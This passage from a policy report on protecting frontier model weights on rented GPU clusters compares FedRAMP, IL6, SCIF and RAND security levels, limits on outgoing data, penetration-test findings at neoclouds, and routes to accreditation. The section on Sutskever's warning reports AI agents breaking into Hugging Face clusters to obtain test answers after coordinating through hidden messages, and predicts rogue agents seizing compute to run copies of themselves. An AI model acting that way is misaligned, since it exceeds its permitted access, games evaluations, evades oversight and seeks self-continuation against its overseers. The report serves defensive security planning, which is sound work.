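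The outline also adds the control against exfiltration, which the moderate baseline lacks, but applies it only once a model is in use or under maintenance, on the grounds that a leak may matter less during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That may suit a factory that uses a model to predict pump failures, but it would be a bad assumption for a frontier lab, which saves copies of its weights throughout training and could have a nearly finished model stolen before release.

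The outline was not written for frontier labs, so judging the project by this alone would be unfair. A later volume will address AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says this volume could link the catalogue's controls to NIST's existing advice on building AI models securely and preventing their misuse, "resources pending". NIST had planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027. Its project page listed no public draft in late October.

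The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST invites organizations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful. If a provider says it follows COSAiS, a lab should ask which overlay it means and which controls it has adopted. A provider with FedRAMP High already has the exfiltration control, so the overlay would add advice on applying it to AI rather than a new requirement.

### How long would a leak take?

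Neither FedRAMP nor IL6 sets a numerical limit on how much data may leave a system. This makes sense for the government, since a single stolen page can reveal a spy's identity. But model weights are useful only in bulk, so a sufficiently slow connection can protect them even from an undetected thief.

RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits of each weight, because models reduced in this way still work fairly well. For a model with 1 TB of 16-bit weights, a useful copy would then take up only 250 GB. Many large models also consist of separate "experts" that handle different inputs, and RAND warns that perhaps a quarter of such a model could be dangerous by itself. A cautious lab would therefore try to stop a leak of even 62.5 GB.

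The table shows how long a thief would need under RAND's suggested limits if the thief could use the whole allowance.

| Limit | Data out per year | Time to leak 62.5 GB | Time to leak 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10-gigabit connection) | Not limited | 50 seconds | About 3 minutes |
| SL3: 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | About 18 years | About 71 years |
| SL3: 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | About five weeks | Five months |
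| SL4: 5% of the weights' size a year | 50 GB | 15 months | Five years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month in total | 600 GB | About five weeks | Five months |

RAND's two SL3 examples allow very different amounts of output. In one, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size a year, which would be 10 GB for this model. In the other, fifty accounts that each used their full limit could take out 60 times that much. The examples are compatible only if a lower limit also applies to all the accounts together, or if the model is about 60 TB. A lab should therefore set a safe total first, then divide it among its researchers. With a total of 10 GB a year, each of 50 researchers would get about 17 MB a month.

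Five weeks is also a pessimistic figure, because it assumes that the thief controls all 50 accounts and uses up every researcher's allowance, which somebody would surely notice. A thief with one account would need more than five years, and one with ten accounts would need about six months. These times are still short enough to matter, because malicious code hidden in a tool that everyone uses could reach many accounts at once.

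RAND adds other restrictions to the SL5 limit, which looks surprisingly generous on its own. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and each disc or drive may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. A thief would have to get at least seven discs or drives past the reviewers to remove 62.5 GB. SL4's limit on network connections still applies.

RAND advises labs to leave a large margin by treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. For the SL4 limit, that would reduce the yearly allowance from 50 GB to 5 GB. The smaller leak would then take more than 12 years instead of 15 months, and the stolen model would probably be obsolete by the time the leak was complete.

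RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both sides may be right about different systems. Fifty gigabytes holds roughly eight billion words of plain text, enough for the test results and logs from a training run but far less than a popular chatbot generates in a year. A limit makes most sense for a cluster that trains models and does not serve the public.

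Thiergart and colleagues adopt the idea but let each lab choose its own figure. They suggest saving capacity by processing results inside the enclave, for example by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its answer. They also note that the method fails unless the outputs a lab needs are much smaller than the weights.

The provider owns most of the cables on a rented cluster, so limiting the lab's own connection would achieve little if the provider kept a fast, separate connection for managing the servers. The contract should put every connection, including those for maintenance, under one limit. Someone should then test that limit by trying to send out a large file of random numbers.

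### What each accreditation supports

A lab can use accreditation as evidence for part of a weight security level, provided that it checks the rest itself.

| Accreditation | What it plausibly supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The provider's part of SL3 | Unshared machines, controlled interfaces to the weights, a stronger red team |
| IL6 | The same, plus SL4's network isolation and much of its staff vetting | A separate room, hardware output limits, confidential computing, audited chips |
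| Top Secret | The same, plus most of SL5's requirements for the building | The hardware measures above, verified components, tightly restricted software |

These are judgments about typical regions, and a good provider may offer some of the missing measures as extras. The main obstacle to unshared machines and a separate room is cost, but neither the provider nor the lab can obtain audited GPUs unless the chip maker cooperates. No accreditation in the table supports SL5 as a whole.

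RAND also requires independent layers of security, which a count of controls does not measure. At SL3 a lab needs two layers, each of which experts believe would hold if the other failed completely. It needs four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Many of FedRAMP High's controls could depend on the same administrator accounts, so they might all fail together if an attacker took over those accounts.

Before signing a lease, a lab can ask the provider to assume that an attacker fully controls the administrator accounts, and to list what would still keep the weights inside the cluster. A hardware output limit would be a good answer, because nobody can raise it without going to the building and changing the equipment. If everything on the list is software that administrators can switch off, the cluster has only one layer of defense and does not meet SL3, whatever accreditation it holds.

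## What GPU neoclouds have and what they lack

Hyperscalers have been building accredited regions for more than a decade, while neoclouds have spent a few years building GPU clusters as fast as they could for customers who rarely asked them to get government approval. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that those customers now include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The six most important neoclouds for frontier work are CoreWeave, Crusoe, Fluidstack, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. None appears to hold a FedRAMP certification, and none is known to run an accredited region for classified data.

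### Missing from the FedRAMP list

Spheron's buyer's guide, *FedRAMP GPU Cloud for AI* (2026), claimed in July that no neocloud held a FedRAMP authorization. Spheron sells GPU capacity pooled from other providers, so it has an interest in how its competitors look, but it admits that it has none either.

Government records support the claim. In May 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace had 648 entries, including many services that no agency had yet authorized, and none belonged to the six companies. (A search for "Lambda" returns LambdaX, an unrelated contract-management product.) In the 30 days to early November, FedRAMP added about 70 services, including the AI coding tools Cursor and Replit, but no neocloud. These lists leave out anything added between June and early October, so a lab should search the live Marketplace before relying on the claim. But CoreWeave, the neocloud with the most visible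 federal ambitions, still wrote in December that it "plans to enter the federal market".

Companies that sell AI software have moved faster. Perplexity has its certification, and OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT was in the Marketplace by May with one agency authorization. A software company can run its product on a cloud that FedRAMP has already certified, while a GPU company has to include its own buildings, networks and hardware in the boundary. Since November, FedRAMP has listed the outside services each certified product depends on and whether those services are certified. A neocloud could be listed there as an uncertified supplier to a certified product.

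Some providers advertise "Ready", a status short of certification. It means that an assessor thinks the provider could get through the process, but no federal official has accepted any risk yet. Akamai, an internet company with a general-purpose cloud, announced that an assessor had found it "High Ready", but in May its cloud had no agency authorizations. Vultr, another independent GPU cloud, describes "Ready" as its next milestone and Moderate authorization as its eventual goal.

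An agency that needs certified GPUs today has to use a hyperscaler, but Spheron says dedicated GPU capacity there is scarce and often has a waiting list. Spheron found that Oracle names two NVIDIA chips inside its FedRAMP High boundary, the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022). A lab training a frontier model needs newer chips in far larger numbers, which is largely why it uses a neocloud.

The six companies compare as follows with the elements of a government region. The information on commercial audits of CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius comes from Spheron's comparison.

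| Company | Commercial audits | Isolated region | Accredited facility | Staff | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | SOC 2, ISO 27001 or similar | Planned | Planned | Export-control limits on at least one job | None; pursuing it |
| Lambda | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and three related standards | Offers air-gapped clusters | None known | US-based | None |
| Crusoe and Nebius | SOC 2, ISO 27001 or similar | None known | None known | No public government-style vetting | None |
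| Fluidstack and Nscale | Not in Spheron's comparison | None known | None known | No public government-style vetting | None |

Without a certification, none of the six has to follow FedRAMP's schedule for scanning for flaws and fixing them. They may monitor their systems well, but a customer has to learn that from the company. Nebius is based in Amsterdam and Nscale in London, so either would also have to satisfy American officials about its foreign ownership before doing classified work.

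Lambda has the strongest credentials on paper after CoreWeave. Lambda's *From CRADA to production in record time* lists the Air Force, the Navy and the Department of Energy as users. Lambda supports agencies partly through cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which the government and a company work on a project together. An agency's logo on a provider's website therefore shows that some part of the agency has worked with the company, but not that an official approved a cluster for sensitive data.

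### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show

Neoclouds usually answer security questions with two commercial credentials. These are worth having, but they were not designed to test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal something.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm judges whether a company's controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system and chooses its own controls. Only the security criteria are required, but the company can add others, such as confidentiality and availability.

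A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. For example, if a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day, the auditor checks when it closed the accounts of a sample of people who left during the period. The auditor records any failures in the report, which customers can normally read after signing a confidentiality agreement.

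ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must have a repeatable way of identifying its risks, choosing controls, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. An outside certifier checks this, returns every year and renews the certificate every three years. The standard includes a reference list of controls, but the company may leave some out if it explains why. Lambda also holds certificates for three related standards, which cover cloud controls, privacy and keeping a business running through a disruption.

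A company with both credentials has probably thought about its risks and mostly does what it says it does, and a provider with neither would worry most corporate customers. But neither standard requires US citizens, a separate region or an air gap. FedRAMP High has its faults, and as in a SOC 2 audit, the provider pays the examiner. But FedRAMP High sets a fixed list of controls and requires a federal official to sign off on the remaining risk, whereas in a SOC 2 audit the provider draws up most of the list and nobody in government is involved.

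Audit scope is a problem here too. A neocloud often leases its data center, and its SOC 2 report can exclude the landlord's controls. Only the landlord's report, if there is one, would then cover the guards, cameras and door locks. A lab should ask for both reports and check that they cover the hall holding its cluster. It should also read the auditor's list of exceptions, because a logo on a trust page doesn't show whether the auditor found failures.

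### What testers found inside

Better evidence comes from people who have rented the clusters and inspected them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, rates GPU clouds in its ClusterMAX series. The latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), reviewed 77 providers on criteria that included security, reliability, performance and price. Many of its security findings had appeared three weeks earlier in the August article.

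Between April and July 2026 the testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth, working from a customer's position. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions that were still safe, looked at how each provider had set up its networks and storage, and in some cases built a working attack to prove that a flaw was real. All the flaws they found were already public, some for more than three years.

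Even so, Nanos and colleagues repeatedly saw information about other customers. One provider's monitoring system separated customers only in the dashboard's display, and the credential behind the dashboard could read every customer's logs. Those customers included banks, telecommunications companies and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies.

At another provider, customers shared the cluster management software, much of which was at least two years out of date. The testers asked for a second account and showed that they could run commands in it from the first. One real customer on the same machines sold access to AI models to the public, so an attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps altered the answers.

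Two more providers had not properly separated customers on the private network that connects their GPU servers. On one of these networks, the testers could list 532 names and connection points, some belonging to other customers, and did not probe further.

Nanos and colleagues mostly blame poor design. In a badly designed cloud, one outdated program or wrong setting is enough to expose every customer. Several providers separated customers' programs only lightly, using containers that share one operating system, and the testers broke out of them. Where the provider had also put each container inside its own virtual machine, the testers got no further, but they didn't try to break out of the virtual machine. RAND calls for two independent layers of separation at SL3, while some of these clouds had only one, which the testers broke through.

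All the providers either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one within the 90 days allowed, and the provider with the intelligence agency's data took less than a week. But the cloud with the shared management software needed reminders over several months. Some providers were slow, silent or hostile, and the testers warned those providers' customers and investors. One company's marketing team asked twice for a sentence about an earlier finding to be removed because it might damage the brand.

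Only a few of the tested providers had an automated system for tracking new security bulletins. Most of the others patched once a month or less often, while FedRAMP recommends that Class D providers deal with the most dangerous flaws within a day. Together was the only neocloud the testers knew of that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

Nanos and colleagues do not name the providers in the worst cases, so readers cannot fairly attribute those failures to CoreWeave or Lambda. SemiAnalysis also sells research about this industry and benefits from the attention an alarming article attracts. But the providers' fixes are strong evidence that the problems were real. Hyperscalers also failed some checks. Microsoft's Azure had an NVIDIA driver below the minimum safe version on clusters the testers used.

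ClusterMAX ratings are a poor guide to security by themselves because each one combines security with price, support and performance. The ratings also cover clusters that the provider manages for the customer, which the largest labs usually don't rent. CoreWeave and Nebius hold the top rating, Platinum, and Lambda has Silver. Crusoe has dropped to Bronze, and Fluidstack, which announced a Gold rating in the previous edition, has moved to "Unavailable".

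### Sutskever's warning

Two days after the August article, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, posted a warning that Nanos and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity", and that when AI agents next go rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". He called on neoclouds to strengthen their defenses and on companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them.

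Sutskever may have had a recent example in mind. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and gained control of several of its clusters, apparently to get the answers to a test. Nanos and colleagues recount that the agents had spent weeks before the break-in leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server. Sutskever's prediction that the next agents will seek GPUs is a guess, but a sensible one, since a model trying to keep running would need computers to run on.

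His scenario differs from the one behind RAND's levels, in which a thief copies the weights and takes them elsewhere. A neocloud holds the weights and the means to run them in the same building, so an attacker who controlled the cluster could run a stolen model without moving it. A limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent that. The lab would need to notice unapproved jobs, which is a good reason to compare the jobs running on the machines with a list of approved ones.

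### What a neocloud can do better

Most of the failures above involved something customers shared, so a lab that rents a whole cluster avoids many of them. Frontier labs generally rent physical servers ("bare metal") and install their own software. According to Nanos and colleagues, they also insist on "zero-trust" policies, which give a machine no special privileges for being inside the network, and they usually give the provider read-only access.

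A neocloud can isolate customers from each other better than an accredited region. Unlike an ordinary virtual machine in GovCloud, a single-tenant bare-metal cluster meets RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines, as long as its storage and server-management systems are also separate.

New buildings also help, because the rules for SCIFs are awkward to apply to an existing hall. A neocloud that is still designing a hall can plan for one entrance, few cable openings and a hardware limit on outgoing data. Retrofitting these into a busy commercial region would disrupt many customers. Lambda already offers what it describes as air-gapped versions of its largest clusters, a product line that runs from 4,000 to more than 165,000 GPUs.

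The industry also has some security expertise. Fluidstack's security chief contributed to the SL5 Standard, so at least one neocloud has had someone thinking about the strongest attackers. A lab can infer little from this about the data halls Fluidstack runs today, but it is a good sign for a lab that wants to negotiate over future ones.

Bare metal is risky because the previous customer had full control of the same machines. Many GPU servers have network cards with a small computer inside, which providers use to keep customers separate. By default, the card trusts whoever administers the server, and in a bare-metal cloud that is the customer the card is supposed to contain. Nanos and colleagues found that the path from the server to the card was open on at least one machine. Reinstalling the server's software does not clean the card, so one customer's tampering could remain when the next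 customer takes over.

A lab should therefore require the provider to reinstall the firmware on every server and network card before handing them over. It should also look for credentials that the provider keeps. On one test cluster, a single provider key gave full administrator access to every server, so anyone who stole it would have controlled the whole cluster.

Government clouds get breached too. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents from a few weeks in late 2026, including breaches at the AI company Lightning AI and in the Air Force's Cloud One.

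### CoreWeave's federal plans

CoreWeave has gone furthest toward joining the government's system, though so far mostly through announcements. In October 2025 it launched CoreWeave Federal to sell its cloud to federal agencies and defense contractors (CoreWeave, 2025). It said it would pursue FedRAMP and other authorizations but did not name a level or a date. It also cited its new security and government affairs executives, a larger Washington office, and the public sector work of Weights & Biases, a company it had bought that makes software for tracking AI experiments.

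CoreWeave has been hiring for this. One advertisement, *Federal Compliance, Security Technical Program Manager*, is for a job with access to export-controlled information, open to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees, people granted asylum, and others who can lawfully get access. These requirements come from export rules, which are looser than the rules for a security clearance and don't address the technicians who replace parts in a commercial hall.

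In the second announcement, on July 30, CoreWeave (2026) said it would work with Leidos, a defense contractor. CoreWeave plans to offer its platform in SCIF-accredited data centers, where intelligence and defense agencies could train and run models. Leidos would support the accreditation of the design, run cyber operations, handle data engineering and deal with the agencies. The split makes sense because CoreWeave knows how to run GPUs and Leidos has long experience with the approvals that CoreWeave has yet to get.

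The announcement is mostly about what CoreWeave "intends" and "plans" to do, and it describes features that are "envisioned". CoreWeave did not name a site, size, customer or opening date, or say who owns the data centers or whether they have been built. What gets deployed will depend on "mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities", so Congress has to provide the money. *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that, according to a CoreWeave filing, the arrangement depends on definitive agreements that the companies had not yet signed.

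More than a year after the launch, CoreWeave's federal page still lists no authorization. That isn't necessarily slow, because Amazon had the CIA's contract before it opened its first classified region, and CoreWeave has announced no comparable customer. A company would be taking a large risk if it filled a SCIF with GPUs before an agency had agreed to use them.

Even if CoreWeave's planned classified service succeeds, The Next Web expects it to be tiny beside the rest of the company's business, which passed one gigawatt of active power in early 2026 and had contracts for more than 3.5 gigawatts. CoreWeave describes the planned capacity as dedicated to government work, so a private lab couldn't simply rent some of it. The lab's own cluster would be in a different building with different staff, and any authorization CoreWeave won for the classified service wouldn't cover it. The lab might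 benefit indirectly if CoreWeave applied what it learned to its commercial data halls, but the lab would have to ask which practices had carried over.

For a lab renting an ordinary CoreWeave cluster in December 2026, the gaps look like this:

| Element | What exists | What CoreWeave plans for government | What the lab should put in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated region | Commercial clusters | A cloud dedicated to intelligence and defense agencies | No sharing of servers, storage or management systems |
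| Accredited facility | None announced | Space in SCIF-accredited data centers | An inspection of the lab's own hall by former government accreditors |
| Network isolation | No accredited air gap announced | Classified cloud services | A list of every connection, with one output limit over all of them |
| Vetted staff | Export-control limits on at least one compliance job | Leidos to lead security architecture and customer delivery | Screening for everyone who can enter the hall or administer the servers, including the landlord's staff |
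| Continuous monitoring | Commercial audits; the top ClusterMAX rating, which covers much besides security | Federal security controls and auditability | Deadlines for fixes, regular scan results and firmware checks |
| Government authorization | None known | FedRAMP and others, with no level or date | An independent assessment against the weight security level the lab needs |

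## Routes to accreditation for a neocloud or an AI lab

A company cannot apply on its own for most of the approvals that classified clouds hold. These approvals exist to protect the government's information, so a neocloud or lab generally needs a government contract that involves classified information and a sponsor that wants the company to have access to it. A private training run provides neither, so a lab that only wants to protect its own model cannot use most of the strictest routes, though some routes remain open.

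### Facility clearance

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff may see classified information. Storing that information in the company's building requires a separate approval. The main rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a federal regulation available on eCFR. DCSA administers them for the Defense Department.

Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company may not apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified access for a legitimate government purpose. Sponsorship can start as early as the bidding stage if bidders must read classified documents. DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) lists eleven requirements, including that the company be organized under American law, be located in the United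 States and have a record of honest dealing.

Some managers also need personal clearances, including the senior manager in charge, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. The last two must be US citizens employed by the company, and no one can fill either post while their clearance is pending.

DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control and influence, starting with a disclosure form, the SF 328. Besides examining shareholdings, DCSA can ask a company to end a foreign loan, reduce its income from abroad or deal with problem debt, which could be difficult for neoclouds that borrow heavily to buy GPUs. If a foreign investor has too few votes to win a board seat, a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters may be enough. Foreign owners who control the company can keep a minority of the board seats under a special security agreement,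 but the company then needs an extra government finding before it can handle Top Secret information. Nebius and Nscale would have to put any classified work in an American subsidiary.

DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* cites a 2022 DCSA document that sets targets for the company to submit its package by day 20 and its managers' applications and fingerprints by day 45. *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck*, by the consultancy ISI, puts the average at 120 to 180 days or more. The wait may be longer, because the company's clearance can't become final until its managers have theirs, and contractors' first Secret clearances averaged 197 days in 2026. DCSA can grant an interim clearance in the meantime. Poor paperwork causes many of the delays. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700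 packages a year and returns 67% as incomplete.

DCSA keeps overseeing the company after granting the clearance. It authorizes the company's classified computer systems, can reconsider the clearance if the company's ownership or debts change, and can end it when the company no longer needs access. Companies may not use a facility clearance in advertising, so a lab has to ask a neocloud directly whether it has one.

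### Can private weights go into a classified system?

Private weights can enter a classified system, and some almost certainly have. AWS offers Bedrock, its service for running AI models from several companies, in its Top Secret cloud. Agencies use these models like any other commercial software. But this arrangement protects the agency's questions and documents much more than it protects the weights, because the model's owner still has the original on its commercial systems, where it would be easier to steal.

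To protect a model in a classified region, a lab would have to train it and keep every copy there. The lab would need a government contract that called for this, and it could not create the need for a classified region by having its own model classified. According to the eCFR, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. If a cleared contractor develops something outside a classified contract, it can be classified only if it also incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. A commercial model trained on public text and the lab's own data meets neither condition, even if the lab considers it dangerous.

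Information about nuclear weapons is an exception, because the Energy Department can classify it under the Atomic Energy Act even if a private company produced it. It is unclear how officials would apply that power to a model that had learned to design warheads.

Suppose instead that an agency pays a lab to fine-tune a model on Secret reports. Contractors who restate classified information in a new form must mark the result as classified too. The fine-tuned weights would probably count as a new form, since nobody could inspect billions of numbers and confirm they contained nothing from the reports. The lab would then have to treat the weights as Secret. The original model outside the system would remain unclassified, as long as nothing flowed back to it.

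**Ownership.** Classification does not by itself give the government title to a model. A contractor may keep marking work it developed independently as company property, unless that work builds on government material or earlier deliverables. But a lab that owns Secret weights may show them only to cleared people who need them. When the contract ends, the lab must return whatever the government supplied or was due to receive. It may normally keep copies of government material for two years, and needs the agency's agreement to keep them longer. If the lab loses its clearance, it must hand over all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. That material could include a model the lab spent a great deal to train.

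**Release.** A contractor cannot declassify anything on its own authority, even after the declassification date on the label has passed. Declassification also does not by itself give permission to publish. A lab that believes something is wrongly classified can challenge the decision. After 60 days without a written answer, it turns to DCSA, and after 120 days it can appeal to an interagency panel. Four months is a long wait when a model may be out of date within a year.

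The lab would also be unable to assign some of its own researchers to classified work, which would divide the staff of a lab with many foreign researchers. Contractors must try to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may need classified access. A limited access authorization allows exceptions for non-citizens with rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs, but it never covers Top Secret or intelligence information.

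For most labs, it makes sense to train models outside the classified region, copy finished models into it when an agency wants them there, and keep any classified fine-tuned versions inside. The classified system's protections then don't cover the main training cluster.

### AWS Secret Cloud for Industry

The closest precedent for a private company renting a classified cloud is AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which Amazon launched on June 30, 2026. Before then, contractors generally had to build their own computer rooms for classified programs. MeriTalk reports that a cleared contractor can now have its own tenancy inside the Secret region that the Defense Department uses.

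The service is open to defense contractors, research institutions and other organizations in the National Industrial Security Program. The cloud has an IL6 provisional authorization from DISA. Each customer's own system goes through the process DCSA already uses for classified systems on contractors' premises. Amazon guides customers through that approval and then sets up a private, dedicated network connection from their existing secure facilities. A new customer therefore follows roughly these steps:

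1. It obtains a facility clearance and a classified contract.
2. It confirms that the contract allows the use of a commercial cloud.
3. It gets DCSA's authorization for the system it will run there.
4. It connects an approved facility of its own to the region and starts work.

The second step is easy to overlook. DCSA (2024) issued a letter explaining how it checks that the government customer has authorized commercial cloud services. Edwards (2024) reports in *DCSA Issues Industry Security Letter on Use of Commercial Cloud Services* that contractors who decide to use the cloud only after signing the contract need the contracting officer's approval, which can be given by email.

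Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to run classified work on the service. Amazon says that Northrop's first project would otherwise have required months of hardware purchases, and that customers can now set up a new environment in days. That comparison excludes the time needed for the first three steps. Amazon itself took years to get this far, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). Dave Levy, the Amazon vice president in charge, credited DISA and DCSA for their part.

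Customers pay for what they use, and Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits over three years to help organizations move. The credits are divided among many contractors, so each share is useful for a pilot project but tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

Amazon describes the workloads as "contractor-owned", which could mislead a lab. A contractor owns and manages its system on the service, but the work is still classified and done for the government. A lab with a classified contract could use the service to fine-tune a model for that contract. It could not move its next commercial model there just because the region is more secure than its rented cluster.

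The service might be too small anyway. Amazon has not published its GPU count. Levy said Amazon would invest up to $50 billion to provide 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity across GovCloud and its Secret and Top Secret regions. That is more than CoreWeave's active power in early 2026, but Amazon will divide it among three security levels and many government customers.

The service provides much the same evidence of weight security as any other IL6 region, but it may have one advantage. Amazon promises each contractor a "physically and logically isolated environment". If that covers servers, storage and the machines that hold encryption keys, it would meet RAND's SL3 rule against sharing them. A lab would need to ask Amazon, which might mean only that the region as a whole is isolated from other regions.

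### Sharing a cleared site

A neocloud that wants classified business but has no clearance can work with a contractor that has one, as CoreWeave plans to do with Leidos. The cleared company can run the site and sponsor the neocloud for a clearance. Until DCSA grants that clearance, the neocloud could supply the hardware, but its employees could not access classified information, so the partner's staff would have to run the cluster.

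A neocloud that wins the contract itself still needs a clearance, even if it hands all the secret work to subcontractors, because eCFR requires a prime contractor's clearance to be at least as high as its subcontractors'. A joint venture can get a clearance only if the partners set it up as a separate legal entity, rather than relying on an agreement between them.

Companies can also rent an approved room. Westway Services Group has SCIFs in Virginia, Missouri and Colorado that are already connected to Amazon's Top Secret cloud. AWS says that this gives approved companies access in weeks, whereas building a SCIF, buying equipment and getting every approval can take more than three years. These are a vendor's figures, and the weeks presumably start after the company has its clearance and contract. The room is mainly for cleared engineers to use the cloud remotely, so a lab could use it to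 support an agency's models but not to house thousands of GPUs.

A provider that wants its own IL6 region has much more work to do. The AWS Secret region passed an evaluation of 859 controls, about twice as many as in FedRAMP High. AWS refers to delays of 18 to 24 months under the frameworks for classified systems, and says its consulting partners have cut preparation from over a year to a few months. These times are for companies bringing software to a region Amazon has already built, so a neocloud that also had to build the region should expect to take longer.

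### Approving your own site

Under the SL5 Standard, a lab can protect whatever it chooses without a sponsor, a clearance or a government contract. The drawback is that the lab approves its own building.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets a lab apply only part of the SCIF rules, depending on which threats it wants to guard against. A lab worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys can use a smaller set of requirements than one that also wants to prevent sabotage or protect its research methods. Two labs could therefore both say they follow the draft but have quite different buildings, so a customer should ask which threats a site's approval covers.

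The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. That is possible only if they have already built the right walls and ordered the right chips. Until suitable chips are available, a site built to the draft might reach SL4, but its operator could not credibly claim SL5. There is no public estimate of what a complete site would cost.

### A site the government owns

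Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the government build the site itself. He believes that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and that companies are unlikely to build one without government support.

He gives two reasons why the market will not solve the problem. A company suffers only part of the harm when a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and a lab that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. The second argument is weaker for measures that are cheap relative to a cluster, such as better staff screening, but it applies well to a building that costs billions and slows research.

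Nevo would have the government proceed in three stages:

1. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would study whether such a site is feasible, together with the Defense and Energy departments. They would look at existing buildings and at the legal powers required.
2. One of the two departments would build or fund small prototypes that run finished models but do not train large ones from scratch. These could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turned out to need protection after training.
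3. The government would then build full-scale SL5 sites with industry. It would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars.

The plan also covers what a private site lacks, and no private accreditor could offer all of it. The military would help with physical security and intelligence agencies with counterintelligence. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them through unknown software flaws and break-ins. For staff vetting, Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law and points to nuclear power regulation as a precedent.

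But the labs would be putting their most valuable property in a government building. Officials can classify some information under government control, so a lab would want the operating agreement to state that storing weights at the site does not put them under that control. It would also want to settle in advance who can stop a training run, who can release a model and whether foreign researchers may take part. The national laboratories show that private organizations can run government sites, but the laboratories' main customer is the government, and nobody has shown that competing AI companies would share such a site.

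Starting with prototypes makes sense because it would test the guards, chips and working arrangements before anyone spends tens of billions, but it would do little for a lab that needs to train a model in 2027.

### The routes compared

The weight security levels in this table are judgments about what an approval could support if the lab fills the gaps on its side. "Private weights" means the weights of a commercial model that no agency has ordered.

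| Route | Who approves | What it may host | Time and cost | Level it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | An agency, then FedRAMP | Unclassified federal data; private weights | About six months by an old estimate; $300,000 to $3.7 million in GAO's survey, which covered all levels | The provider's part of SL3 |
| IL5 | DISA | Controlled unclassified defense data; private weights if the provider accepts them | Additional work after FedRAMP; no public price | The same |
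| The company's own IL6 region | DISA, with DCSA for a contractor's building | Defense work up to Secret | Probably more than two years, plus the cost of a separate region | SL3, with SL4's network isolation and much of its vetting |
| A cleared contractor's site | DCSA | Work for a classified contract | At least several months if the newcomer needs its own clearance | Depends on the site; at best about the same as IL6 |
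| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry | DISA for the cloud, DCSA for the customer's system | Classified contract work up to Secret | Days to set up once approved; pay for use | The same as IL6 |
| Rented SCIF | An agency's accrediting official | Staff working on classified contracts | Weeks, according to the vendor | Much of SL5's building security, but for an office |
| SL5 Standard | The company's security chief | Anything, including private weights | Aims for 2028 or 2029; no public price | SL4 for now; SL5 if suitable chips arrive |
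| Government-owned site | The government | Private weights, if an agreement allows | Not started; tens of billions of dollars | SL5 by design |

A lab that wants to train a private model can currently use only the first two routes and the SL5 Standard. The first two routes leave most of SL4 uncovered, and under the SL5 Standard nobody outside the company has to approve a site.

### What new law and policy could change

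Congress has come closest to extending government security rules to AI weights in the defense authorization act for 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025, archived by AGORA) requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for AI systems it acquires, covering their weights, source code and training data. The strictest tier must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". The department must then change its contracting rules to require companies that develop, store or host this AI to follow the framework.

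If the department buys a lab's model, the framework might apply to the commercial weights behind it and to the cluster where the lab trained them, which could be run by a neocloud. But the act defines a covered company as one with an agreement with the department, so a neocloud that deals only with the lab would not be covered directly. The department could still require the lab to pass the rules on to its suppliers. The section does not cover models that the department never acquires.

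The department must weigh the benefits against the risk of slowing AI development, and the act sets no deadline for the rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the department owed Congress a status update by June 16, 2026. The framework is supposed to extend existing ones such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for checking defense contractors' security, which began with the defense act for 2020 and became final in late 2025. A neocloud should not delay a building in the hope that the new framework will soon specify what to build.

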